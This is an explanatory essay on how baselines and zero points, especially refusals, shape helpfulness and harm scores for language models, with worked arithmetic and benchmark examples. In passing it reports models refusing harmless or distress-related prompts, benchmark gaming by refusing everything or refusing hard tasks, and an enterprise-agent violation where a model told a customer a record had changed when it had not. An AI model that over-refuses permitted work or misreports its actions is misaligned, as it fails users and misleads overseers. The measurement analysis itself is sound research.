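# How baselines in scoring language model responses for helpfulness and harm shape measured improvement

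## Scores, refusals and reference responses

A language model's reply to a prompt can receive one score for how much it helps the user and another for how much harm it might do. Developers use these scores to train models, to choose which of several candidate replies to show the user, and to rank models. A score of 6 means little by itself, because it depends on the scale's *zero point*, the response or outcome that is scored as neither gain nor loss. The zero point might be a refusal, a stock reply, another model's answer, or whatever the user would have managed alone. A *reference response* is a particular reply against which a scorer measures other replies to the same prompt.

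### Who or what does the scoring

The scorer may be a person, a language model with written instructions, a reward model or a safety classifier. Their scores mean rather different things, although they look alike.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to help as far as safety policy allows, three to five human reviewers rated the safety of each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). They did not see OpenAI's content policy and used their own judgment about whether a reply could enable harm. People disagree a good deal about this. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, raters labelled replies harmful or safe, and their agreement averaged 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When four raters graded the prompts for harmfulness, they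 ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order, but their median grades ranged from 2 to 4. This is roughly what one would expect if each rater had a different zero point.

A *judge* is any person or model that scores responses or picks the better of two. Model judges are faster and cheaper than people, and they usually work from a rubric, a written account of what earns each grade. Yuan and colleagues' judge graded helpfulness from 1 (no value) to 4 (clear guidance that fully addresses the request) and marked safety separately as 0 or 1. It also rated harm on a four-step scale that combines how bad the worst outcome would be with how likely it is. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) had one judge give each response three scores: 0 or 1 for whether it fulfilled the request, 1 to 5 for harmfulness and 1 to 5 for helpfulness. They chose GPT-4o as their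 main judge because it agreed best with three annotators who scored 100 question-and-answer pairs by hand.

A good rubric helps, at least if the judge can follow it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave small Qwen 3 models pairs of replies from a safety test and counted how often they picked the better one. The model with 4 billion parameters went from 84% with a plain prompt to 95% with a rubric. The model with 0.6 billion was close to guessing with the plain prompt, at 48%, and fell to 44% with the rubric.

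Swapping the judge changes individual verdicts too. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between three automated safety judges ranged from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.66, although averages over many replies showed much the same trends with each judge. Some benchmarks combine judges for this sort of reason. For *HELM Safety*, a 2024 benchmark, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues averaged the scores of two model judges on a scale from 0 to 1.

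A *reward model* is a model that developers train on human preferences so that it gives each response a single number, for use in training or selection. The standard recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, starts from pairs of replies in which a person preferred one. If the model gives replies $i$ and $j$ the scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $i$ is

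$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training on preferences pushes a reward model to score the preferred reply above the other. The training formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the preferences don't determine where zero falls, and a reward of 0 has no meaning of its own. Some reward models have a scale with fixed ends. Yuan and colleagues trained one for safety, where 0 means a severe or definite policy violation and 1 means full compliance, and another for helpfulness that also runs from 0 to 1.

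Safety classifiers, or guard models, read a reply and label it safe or unsafe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the usual calculation. The classifier attaches a raw score $z$ to each of the two words, and these turn into

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

An operator picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system flags every reply with $p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$.

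$p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the classifier's confidence that a reply is unsafe, not the probability of harm, since a reply can deserve the label without anybody getting hurt. That confidence can also be unreliable. If a classifier is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred replies it scores at 0.2 should be unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the classifiers that were best at telling safe from unsafe gave less reliable probabilities, and that one of them, Qwen3Guard, made substantially more errors at above 90% confidence than the best-calibrated model did. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that the scores shift when only the wording changes, including refusal-style wording, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a refusal's score as a fixed reference point.

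### Scoring one response or comparing two

Any of these scorers can give a single reply a numerical score. People and model judges can also compare two replies and pick one. Researchers sometimes mix the two methods. In the OpenAI study, for example, human reviewers rated safety one reply at a time but chose the more helpful of two replies. In *SHARD* (2026), people chose between two replies on both helpfulness and harmlessness, with ties allowed. The model judge matched the human majority on helpfulness in 76% of cases.

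Scoring replies separately can produce far more ties than comparing them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of replies both ways. When it scored each reply separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, largely because it used only about twenty of the available values. When it compared the two replies directly, 3.9% tied. Direct comparison also revealed differences that the separate scores did not show. Among the pairs that had tied on separate scores although the reference labels preferred one reply, direct comparison gave a verdict 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

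Other results count against comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports two smaller judges whose average scores for paired replies differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When asked to choose, they still picked winners, but the winners often changed when the comparison was repeated. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding irrelevant features to a reply flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of separate scores. These findings can probably all be true, because comparison helps a capable judge detect small real differences but creates false ones when the replies differ little or the worse reply has been made to look better.

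A comparison also has no zero point, because reply B can be better than reply A even when both are worse than no reply. To measure a gain from preferences, evaluators have to choose which response to use as A.

### Three things called "baseline"

That A usually goes by the name of "baseline", and the word covers at least three different things.

"Baseline" can mean a reference response, which is one reply to the same prompt. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) presents a method for choosing among candidate replies that compares each one with a "baseline answer" that is safe and unhelpful. Kaiyom and colleagues likewise print a stock refusal to a harmful request under the heading "Baseline Model Response".

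A baseline can also be another system. The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single *anchor model* to avoid comparing all models with each other (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*). For every grade except the highest, the safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025) divides the percentage of a system's replies that violate the benchmark's rules by the same percentage for a *reference system*. This baseline is a rate over a whole set of prompts, and the reference system may have done badly on the particular prompt one cares about.

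A baseline can also be a person working without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices spent up to eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, one group with language models and the other with the internet. The resources allowed to the second group are the *control condition*. The trial measures what people manage to do, regardless of what the text of any reply looks like.

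The same reply can score differently against each of the three baselines. A detailed answer to a chemistry question could be riskier than a refusal, safer than the answer last year's model would have given, and no more dangerous than the first page of web search results.

In a fourth use, the most common in machine-learning papers, a baseline is the older method that a new one is meant to beat. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh use the word both for their safe reply and for the rival selection methods in their results. Jayarao and colleagues use it for the plain judging prompt. The word does not have this fourth meaning here.

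### Why a refusal looks like zero

A *flat refusal*, such as "I cannot help with that," declines without giving an explanation or alternative. As a reference response, it is available for every prompt and takes no effort to write, whereas an earlier model's answer has to be generated and may itself be harmful. A flat refusal contains no instructions that anyone could misuse, but it also doesn't answer the prompt. Systems that select among candidate responses often use one as a *safe fallback*, a fixed low-risk reply for when no candidate is acceptable.

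Nguyen and Tran-Thanh state explicitly that the fallback should contain no useful information and carry no risk. They subtract its helpfulness and risk scores from those of every candidate to get each candidate's *helpfulness lift* and *extra risk*, so the fallback scores zero on both. But any reply used as the fallback would score zero, even a dangerous one, so the zeros cannot show that a refusal is useless or that it is harmless, and either claim could be false.

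Only a flat refusal is a plausible zero point for usefulness. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed 480 people replies that ranged from a flat refusal through an explained refusal and a redirection to partial and full compliance. Partial compliance, meaning general information without the actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The paper classifies partial compliance as a kind of refusal, so "a refusal" covers replies that differ considerably in usefulness.

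The person who receives a refusal may value it below zero. In an experiment with 599 people, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent, so the value of the same response can depend on how common refusals are. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, and the results may not apply to refusals for safety. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a refusal that spares someone a false belief helps them even if it annoys them.

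Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly rejects the assumption of zero risk. It says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help has downsides in most cases, though they are sometimes worth accepting. The hardest test is how a model responds to a person who discloses suicidal thoughts. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts about suicide and self-harm, and had a judge check each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. Most of the models hardly ever refused, but Phi-4-mini refused or otherwise failed to engage with 21 to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. The paper argues that this can itself be a safety failure.

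It does not follow that any answer beats a refusal. When Goel and colleagues suppressed the internal activity that drives refusals in two of the models, explicit refusals nearly vanished, and on the Reddit posts the share of replies with at least one fault went *up*, from 45% to 71% in one model and from 48% to 72% in the other. What worked was telling the models how to respond. With a protocol written with clinicians, plus labels for the themes in each post, the share fell to between 1.9 and 3.3% across all eight models. So there was plenty of room below the refusal and plenty above it. (The judge checked text. Nobody measured what happened to the people who wrote the posts.)

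In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users who had sought mental-health support from language models called generic referrals dismissive, and one worried that an unneeded call to a crisis line could bring police to their home. The professionals in the same study acknowledged that a referral can feel like abandonment but still judged crisis support from a model to be the greater risk. Scoring a refusal as zero risk seems a fair approximation when harm can come only from the requested information, as with instructions for a bomb, but it is a bad one when the person is already in danger.

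### An invented example

Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain with chemicals from a hardware shop, and there are five possible replies. The numbers below are invented. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 10, and risk is the probability that a reply leads to harm.

| Response | Helpfulness | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.01 |
| Explained refusal | 3 | 0.04 |
| Earlier model's answer | 4 | 0.05 |
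| Careful answer | 6 | 0.05 |
| Detailed answer | 8 | 0.20 |

The flat refusal gets 1 for helpfulness because the person learns right away to look elsewhere, and its risk is 0.01 because a few people will go ahead and pour something down the drain without advice. The explained refusal names the products that must never be mixed, which is useful to most readers but could give a reckless one the idea of mixing them. The careful answer carries the same risk as the earlier model's and helps more. The detailed answer includes quantities and a method for stubborn blockages, which some people will get wrong. A real classifier would struggle to tell 0.04 from 0.05, but the example assumes the numbers are correct.

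## Which results change when the zero point moves

In the drain example, the flat refusal scores 1 for helpfulness. A developer can change that score to 0 in two ways. She can subtract 1 from the score of every reply to that prompt, including the refusal, which is *relabelling*. Or she can decide that the refusal was worth less than she first thought and lower only its score, which is *revaluing*. Relabelling shifts all the scores by the same amount, like switching from Celsius to kelvin, while revaluing puts the refusal further below every other reply.

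The two are easy to confuse because they can produce the same lifts. The table below shows the invented helpfulness scores from the drain example. In the last column, the scorer decided that the flat refusal should score 3, then subtracted 3 from every score.

| Response | Raw score | Lift over flat refusal | Lift over explained refusal | Lift over flat refusal, revalued at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
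| Flat refusal | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Explained refusal | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier model's answer | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful answer | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Detailed answer | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns differ only in the entry for the flat refusal. Anyone who sees only the three answers' lifts of 1, 3 and 5 can't tell whether the scorer switched to a more useful reference or rated the old one more highly. Relabelling takes the scorer's opinion of every reply as given, so it doesn't address how highly a refusal should be rated.

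The zero point also has to be moved after the scoring, not by giving the judge a different scale, because judges react to the numbers on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five language models score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity, and changed one feature of the scale at a time. When they replaced a scale such as 0 to 10 with one centred on zero, such as −5 to 5, and converted both to run from 0 to 1, scores moved by 0.085 on average and 20.3% of texts changed category between low, middle and high. Toxicity scores moved most. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, and the models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" even where 0 was the middle of the scale, so many more texts landed in the top category. A detailed rubric made almost no difference. Harm also runs from none to a lot, so a developer who wants a refusal to score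 zero would probably do better to subtract afterwards than to ask the judge for negative numbers.

### What survives relabelling

Write $h(x,y)$ for the helpfulness score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c(x)$ for the number that the developer subtracts from every reply to that prompt. The relabelled score is $h'(x,y) = h(x,y) - c(x)$. For any two replies to the same prompt,

$$h'(x,y_1) - h'(x,y_2) = [h(x,y_1) - c(x)] - [h(x,y_2) - c(x)] = h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2).$$

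The constant cancels, so the careful answer scores 2 points higher than the earlier model's wherever the zero is. The order of the replies also stays the same, because one reply ranks above another exactly when the difference between their scores is positive. When $c(x)$ is the score of a reference response, $h'$ is the helpfulness lift, so ranking the candidates for one prompt by lift gives the same order as ranking them by raw score. The same algebra applies to risk and extra risk.

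To compare two systems, evaluators usually average over many prompts. If systems $A$ and $B$ give the replies $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ to each of $n$ prompts, the gap between their average lifts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[h'(x,A(x)) - h'(x,B(x))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[h(x,A(x)) - h(x,B(x))\big].$$

The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, and usually will when the reference is a refusal. A judge might well give "I cannot help with that" a 1 on a question about drains and a 4 on a request for a bomb recipe. The constant still cancels within each prompt, so the individual differences don't change, and neither do the error bars on the average gap.

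Subtracting a refusal's score on each prompt can change which system leads if the two systems answered different prompts. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the refusal scores 1 on one prompt and 5 on another. System $A$ answers only the first and scores 4, while system $B$ answers only the second and scores 7. $B$ leads by 3 points on raw scores, but $A$ leads by 3 to 2 on lift, the score minus the refusal's score. Subtracting the same constant on every prompt would leave $B$'s 3-point lead unchanged, because it would lower both averages equally.

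| Result | Subtracting one constant everywhere | Subtracting a separate constant for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Order of, or difference between, replies to one prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Average gap between two systems on the same prompts | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Average gap between two systems on different prompts | Unchanged | Can change |
| Top 30% of replies pooled from many prompts | Unchanged | Can change |
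| Percentage gains and ratios of scores | Change | Change |
| Which replies clear a fixed cutoff | Can change | Can change |
| Ranking by helpfulness times safety | Can change | Can change |
| Comparing averages after a curved transformation | Can change | Can change |

### Percentages and ratios

The careful answer scores 2 points higher on helpfulness than the earlier model's answer. Measured from raw zero, the score rises from 4 to 6, or 50%. Measured from the flat refusal, the lift rises from 3 to 5, or 67%. Measured from the explained refusal, it rises from 1 to 3, or 200%. A developer could truthfully publish any of these percentages. If the earlier answer is the baseline, the percentage increase is undefined because the starting lift is 0.

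Moving the zero point can also change which of two systems shows the larger percentage improvement. Suppose one system's score rises from 2 to 4 and another's from 6 to 9 (again, invented numbers). The first has gained 100% and the second 50%. Adding 10 points to every score changes those gains to 17% and 19%.

On an *interval scale*, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which transformations of the numbers preserve their information. On an *ordinal scale*, only the order carries information, so any transformation that preserves order is allowed. On an interval scale, one may multiply by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a *ratio scale*, such as length, one may only multiply by a positive number, because zero means no length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of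 Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. Calling a response "fifty percent more helpful" makes the same mistake, unless someone can define zero helpfulness and justify where the scale puts it.

Ratios of *differences* on an interval scale stay the same when the zero point moves. The detailed answer scores 4 points higher than the earlier one and the careful answer scores 2 points higher, so the first improvement is twice the second wherever the zero is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. According to its *FAQ*, the absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch fixed the scale by placing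 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Helpfulness grades may not form an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on a 1-to-7 rating of agreement, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. If the steps are unequal, a 2-point gain at the bottom of a helpfulness scale may be a different amount of help from a 2-point gain at the top, and moving the zero point won't fix that. Stevens thought that averages of ordinal scores were wrong to the extent that the steps were unequal, but he didn't want to ban them because they often led to useful results in practice. His view seems about right for helpfulness scores too.

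Probabilities are different because they have a real zero. In the drain example, the detailed answer has a 0.20 chance of leading to harm and the careful one 0.05, so the detailed answer is four times as risky. But once an evaluator subtracts a reference, the ratio depends on that reference. Relative to the flat refusal, which has a 0.01 chance, the extra risks are 0.19 and 0.04, a ratio of 4.75. Relative to the explained refusal, at 0.04, they are 0.16 and 0.01, a ratio of 16, even though the detailed answer is still four times as risky as the careful one.

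### Products, cutoffs and curves

An evaluator who wants one number for each reply might multiply helpfulness by safety, where safety is one minus the risk. The careful answer then gets $6 \times 0.95 = 5.7$ and the detailed one gets $8 \times 0.80 = 6.4$, so the detailed answer wins. Add 10 points to both helpfulness scores, and the careful answer wins by $16 \times 0.95 = 15.2$ to $18 \times 0.80 = 14.4$. Nothing about either reply has changed. If the evaluator adds $k$ points to both, the careful answer wins when

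$$(6+k)\times 0.95 > (8+k)\times 0.80, \qquad \text{that is, when } k > 4.67.$$

Adding $k$ to helpfulness adds $k$ times the safety score to the product, so safety counts more as $k$ grows. Subtracting a refusal's score from helpfulness has the opposite effect. When the explained refusal's score is subtracted, the detailed answer wins by 4.0 to 2.85, a proportionally much wider margin than on raw scores.

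There is a reading on which the product makes sense. Suppose that a reply with helpfulness $h$ leads to harm with probability $p$, and that when harm happens the outcome is worth $v$ on the helpfulness scale. Its expected value is

$$(1-p)\,h + p\,v = v + (1-p)(h - v).$$

The leading $v$ is the same for every reply, so ranking by expected value means ranking by safety times helpfulness, with helpfulness measured from the value of the harmful outcome. Multiplying by raw helpfulness scores therefore places an accident with drain chemicals just one point below a flat refusal, which is absurd. Adding 10 to the helpfulness scores before multiplying places the accident at −10. Choosing the zero point means judging how bad harm is, and anyone who uses a product of these scores should state that judgment.

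When lift is negative, multiplying it by safety gives the more dangerous of two equally unhelpful replies the higher score. Measured against the explained refusal, the flat refusal has a lift of −2 and a safety of 0.99, so its product is −1.98. An equally unhelpful reply with a safety of 0.50 would get −1.00 and rank above it. A weighted sum avoids this reversal, and its rankings don't depend on the zero point. If the score is helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times risk, the careful answer beats the detailed one whenever $\lambda$ is above about 13.3, wherever the zero is set. The evaluator still has to choose $\lambda$, but the choice is visible.

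Moving the zero point can also change which replies pass a fixed cutoff. If the rule is to show only replies that score at least 5 for helpfulness, the careful and detailed answers both pass on raw scores. If the developer switches to lift over the explained refusal but keeps the same cutoff, only the detailed answer passes, and it is the riskiest reply on the list. Lowering the cutoff by the same 3 points restores the old result. If the constant subtracted differs between prompts, no single cutoff can restore the old results for all of them. The same problem applies to a risk budget, which is a cutoff that sets the largest extra risk a selection rule allows.

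Developers sometimes transform scores, for example by taking square roots, so that improving a bad reply counts for more than improving a good one. In an invented example, one system scores 4 on each of two prompts and another scores 0 and 9. After taking square roots, the first system averages 2 and the second 1.5. Adding 10 to every score before taking square roots reverses the order, with averages of about 3.74 and 3.76, because the square root curve is nearly straight that far from zero. Any curve that always rises preserves the order of replies to a single prompt, but averages and differences depend on where the scores fall on the curve. This is also true of the log-sigmoid curve that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) apply to rewards in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which is why they first subtract a reference response's reward. Fu, Zhao and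 colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared S-shaped curves in training and found that the versions that subtracted a reference produced consistently higher win rates than those that did not.

### Why reward models have no zero of their own

The formula that reward models use to predict preferences, $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Written out for two replies to prompt $x$, with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it is

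$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Adding any number $C(x)$ to the reward of every reply to the prompt multiplies each exponential by $e^{C(x)}$, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. With rewards of 3.1 and 2.0, the predicted chance that people will prefer the first reply is 75%, and it is the same with rewards of −6.9 and −8.0. The fit to the data is therefore identical, however many preferences the developer collects. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" and that its zero is arbitrary for each prompt.

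Reward models have a free constant for every prompt, because annotators never compare a reply about drains with a reply about income tax. This makes them harder to use than leaderboards. Leaderboards often fit the same formula to models instead of replies, and since a chain of comparisons connects all the models, they have only one free constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets it by making the scores sum to zero. Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models, multiplies its scores by 400 and adds 1000 so that they look like chess ratings, and describes this as "purely cosmetic".

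One way to fix the constant is to let annotators reject everything. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, offered people the candidate replies plus the option of choosing none of them, and assigned that option a reward of 0. The reward of any other reply then equals

$$R(x,y) = \log P(\text{choose } y) - \log P(\text{reject all}),$$

so a positive reward means that people are more likely to choose the reply than to reject the lot. An ordinary reward model has to pick the least bad of several bad replies, whereas this one can report that none is good enough. In their experiments, a system that used this signal accepted 70% fewer unacceptable replies than standard selection did. The zero still depends on the prompt, since people tolerate more from a poem than from a dosage instruction, but at least it now corresponds to something that people do.

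### Comparing replies to different prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that subtracting the reward of a reference response made rewards for different prompts less comparable. Subtraction might be expected to help if a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt, because raw rewards would then not share a common zero.

Researchers took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four replies to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all the replies, and for each model the researchers kept the top 30%, as a developer might when choosing training data. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the average reward of twelve separately generated reference responses to each prompt. This lowered or raised all four replies to a prompt by the same amount, so their order stayed the same, but the average human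 rating of the selected replies fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The average rating was 2.83 for replies selected at random, 3.20 to 3.33 for those selected by raw reward, and 3.73 for those selected by the human ratings themselves. In tests where a program checked whether replies followed explicit instructions, the share of selected replies that passed also fell for all six models.

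Subtracting the references' scores replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected replies, and the replacements were worse. Almost any model replies well to some prompts. The references also score well on those prompts, so good replies to them have small lifts and drop out of the selection. They are replaced by mediocre replies to prompts on which the references scored badly.

Three of the six reward models had learned only from pairwise preferences, and they lost at least as much as the others on the whole. Pairwise preferences do not determine the constant, but the trained network still has to output some number, which evidently carries information about how good the replies to a prompt tend to be. To check this without using the same replies twice, the researchers averaged each model's scores over half of each prompt's replies and people's ratings over the other half. The two averages correlated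 at between 0.22 and 0.31. People's ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38, so the models did fairly well.

This may not hold for every dataset. In HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for about a quarter of the variation in human ratings. In its successor, HelpSteer2, they account for almost none of that variation, but still account for between 34% and 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Much of this variation in the models' scores must come from something other than what the raters saw, so I would be surprised if raw scores were as good a guide on HelpSteer2.

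A fixed cutoff also transfers poorly between the two datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of replies on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. It is unclear how much a better selection helps, because models that the researchers trained on the two selections performed about equally well.

Training on ratings penalises a reward model for getting the constant wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained copies of a small Qwen3 model with and without a term that pulled the average reward for each prompt towards its average human rating. The copies with the term selected replies that people rated 0.118 points higher, although they correctly ordered slightly fewer pairs of replies to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). An evaluator who tested only the ordering would have chosen the copies without the term, which were worse at selecting replies.

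### Errors in the reference score

So far the reference response has had the score it deserves. In practice the scorer makes mistakes about it, as about any other reply. Suppose that reply $i$ has true helpfulness $h_i$ and the scorer's error is $e_i$, and that the reference has true helpfulness $h_0$ and error $e_0$. The measured lift is

$$(h_i + e_i) - (h_0 + e_0) = (h_i - h_0) + e_i - e_0.$$

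The lift of every reply to that prompt uses the same $e_0$. If a judge gives the flat refusal in the drain example a 2 instead of a 1, the lifts of the earlier answer, the careful one and the detailed one fall from 3, 5 and 7 to 2, 4 and 6. The gaps between them stay the same, but the percentage gain from the earlier answer to the careful one rises from 67% to 100%.

The shared error also means that several lifts on the same prompt provide less evidence than they appear to. If the scoring errors are independent and have the same variance $s^2$, each lift has an error variance of $2s^2$, and the errors in any two lifts on the same prompt have a correlation of one half. Five candidates may all appear to beat the refusal because the judge scored that one refusal too low.

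Random errors in the reference tend to average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. If a judge always scores refusals one point too low, every system's average lift over refusing is overstated by one point, however many prompts the test has. The gap between two systems does not change, because both gain the same point.

Averaging several references reduces the random part of the error. With $m$ independent references for each prompt, the correlation between the errors in two lifts falls from one half to $1/(m+1)$, or about 0.08 for twelve. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a similar pattern using other replies to the same prompt as references. Subtracting the score of one such reply lowered selected helpfulness by 0.19 to 0.30 points, and subtracting the average of three lowered it by 0.14 to 0.21. They estimated that even a very large number of references would leave a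 loss of 0.10 to 0.17, so noise explains only part of the loss. The source of the references also mattered. For every reward model, six references from a Qwen model lowered selected helpfulness more than the full set of twelve from Qwen and Llama models.

A reference model's score can appear certain just because the model defines the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the two models that fix its index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty in their scores, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch's uncertainty about how capable those two models are remains, but it is included in the other models' intervals.

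## Where scoring rules place a refusal

Changing only the score given to refusals can change which reply wins and which of two systems looks better. Published scoring rules differ widely in how they score refusals. Some give a refusal full marks, some give it nothing, some add credit for an explanation, and some tests leave refusals out of the calculation.

In an invented example, a test has 50 harmless prompts and 50 harmful ones. Model R refuses all 100. Model M answers all 50 harmless prompts with a helpfulness of 0.8 out of 1. It refuses 45 of the harmful prompts and gives unsafe answers to the other 5, also with a helpfulness of 0.8.

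| Measure | Model R | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that are safe | 100% | 95% |
| CoSA-Score | 0 | 0.36 |
| Violations among answered prompts | Undefined (0 of 0) | 9.1% (5 of 55) |

Most people would probably rather have M, unless the five unsafe answers were very dangerous. Only the CoSA-Score ranks it first.

### Full marks, zero or no score

The simplest safety score is the share of replies that are safe. A refusal always counts as safe, even when the question is harmless, such as how to boil an egg. A model that refuses everything therefore gets the highest possible score, and a model that answers questions can at best tie with it. For this reason, evaluators usually report helpfulness next to the safety score, but readers still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

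Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, proposed the CoSA-Score to combine the two. Their models follow a written description of what a particular customer allows, such as violent scenes for a game studio, and a reply is safe if it keeps to that description. A judge gives reply $i$ a helpfulness $h_i$ between 0 and 1, and a safety mark $f_i$ of 1 if it is safe and −1 if it is not. The score is the average product over $n$ replies:

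$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i f_i.$$

The score here is an average over replies, as in *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The formula printed in the 2024 paper divides by the number of customer descriptions instead. A flat refusal has a helpfulness of 0, so it adds nothing to the total. M gets $(50 \times 0.8 - 5 \times 0.8)/100 = 0.36$.

Giving a refusal zero is only one of the value judgments in this score. The score deducts at most 1 point for an unsafe answer, which cancels a single perfect answer. M earns 40 points on the harmless prompts, so the penalty for each of its five unsafe answers would have to be 8 points for R to draw level. That penalty would be far too harsh for tasteless jokes and far too lenient for working nerve gas recipes. The score deducts nothing for an unsafe reply that helps nobody, such as an insult.

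The comparison also depends on the mix of prompts. On the 50 harmful prompts alone, M would score −0.08 and R would still score 0. M scores higher than R only if harmless prompts make up more than one eleventh of the test.

Si and colleagues used the CoSA-Score on five public safety benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the largest share of safe replies, 97.6%, but scored only 0.154. Their own model, PACT, which steers people who ask for something dangerous towards a safe alternative, was safe 95.9% of the time and scored 0.201. Qwen3-8b, the model they started from, was much more helpful than either, but 29% of its replies were unsafe. It scored 0.011, about what it would have scored by refusing everything.

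In one of their comparisons, the zero for refusals seems to have decided the ranking. They tested the models on most of the 200 prompts that Zhang and colleagues had written for five imaginary customers. Excluding the few prompts that PACT's fixed rules blocked, gpt-oss-120b beat PACT on requests that the customer allowed (0.974 to 0.959) and on ordinary safe requests (0.969 to 0.931). On forbidden requests it scored 0.000 against PACT's 0.150, so PACT won the average of the three by 0.680 to 0.648. If each of gpt-oss-120b's replies to forbidden requests had earned 0.1 for refusing, and PACT's replies had earned nothing extra, the two averages would have been about equal.

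Leaving refusals out of the calculation causes a different problem. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as assistants in a simulated company, running each model three times on each of 41 tasks. In a typical violation, the model told a customer that a record had changed when the system had rejected the change. The violation rate is the number of runs with a violation divided by the number that produced a usable answer. It therefore excludes runs in which the model refused to start, as well as crashes and badly formatted answers.

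Sadon and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out missing runs favours a model that refuses to start a hard task, and they publish the number of missing runs so that readers can correct for it. The correction is small here, because only 33 of 2,337 runs are missing. Claude Fable 5.1 violated in 45 of its 117 answered runs, or 38%. Its rate would be 37% if its six missing runs counted as clean and 41% if they counted as violations. The effect can be much larger when refusals are common. In the invented case, M refused nine out of ten harmful prompts, but its violation rate among those it answered is 100%.

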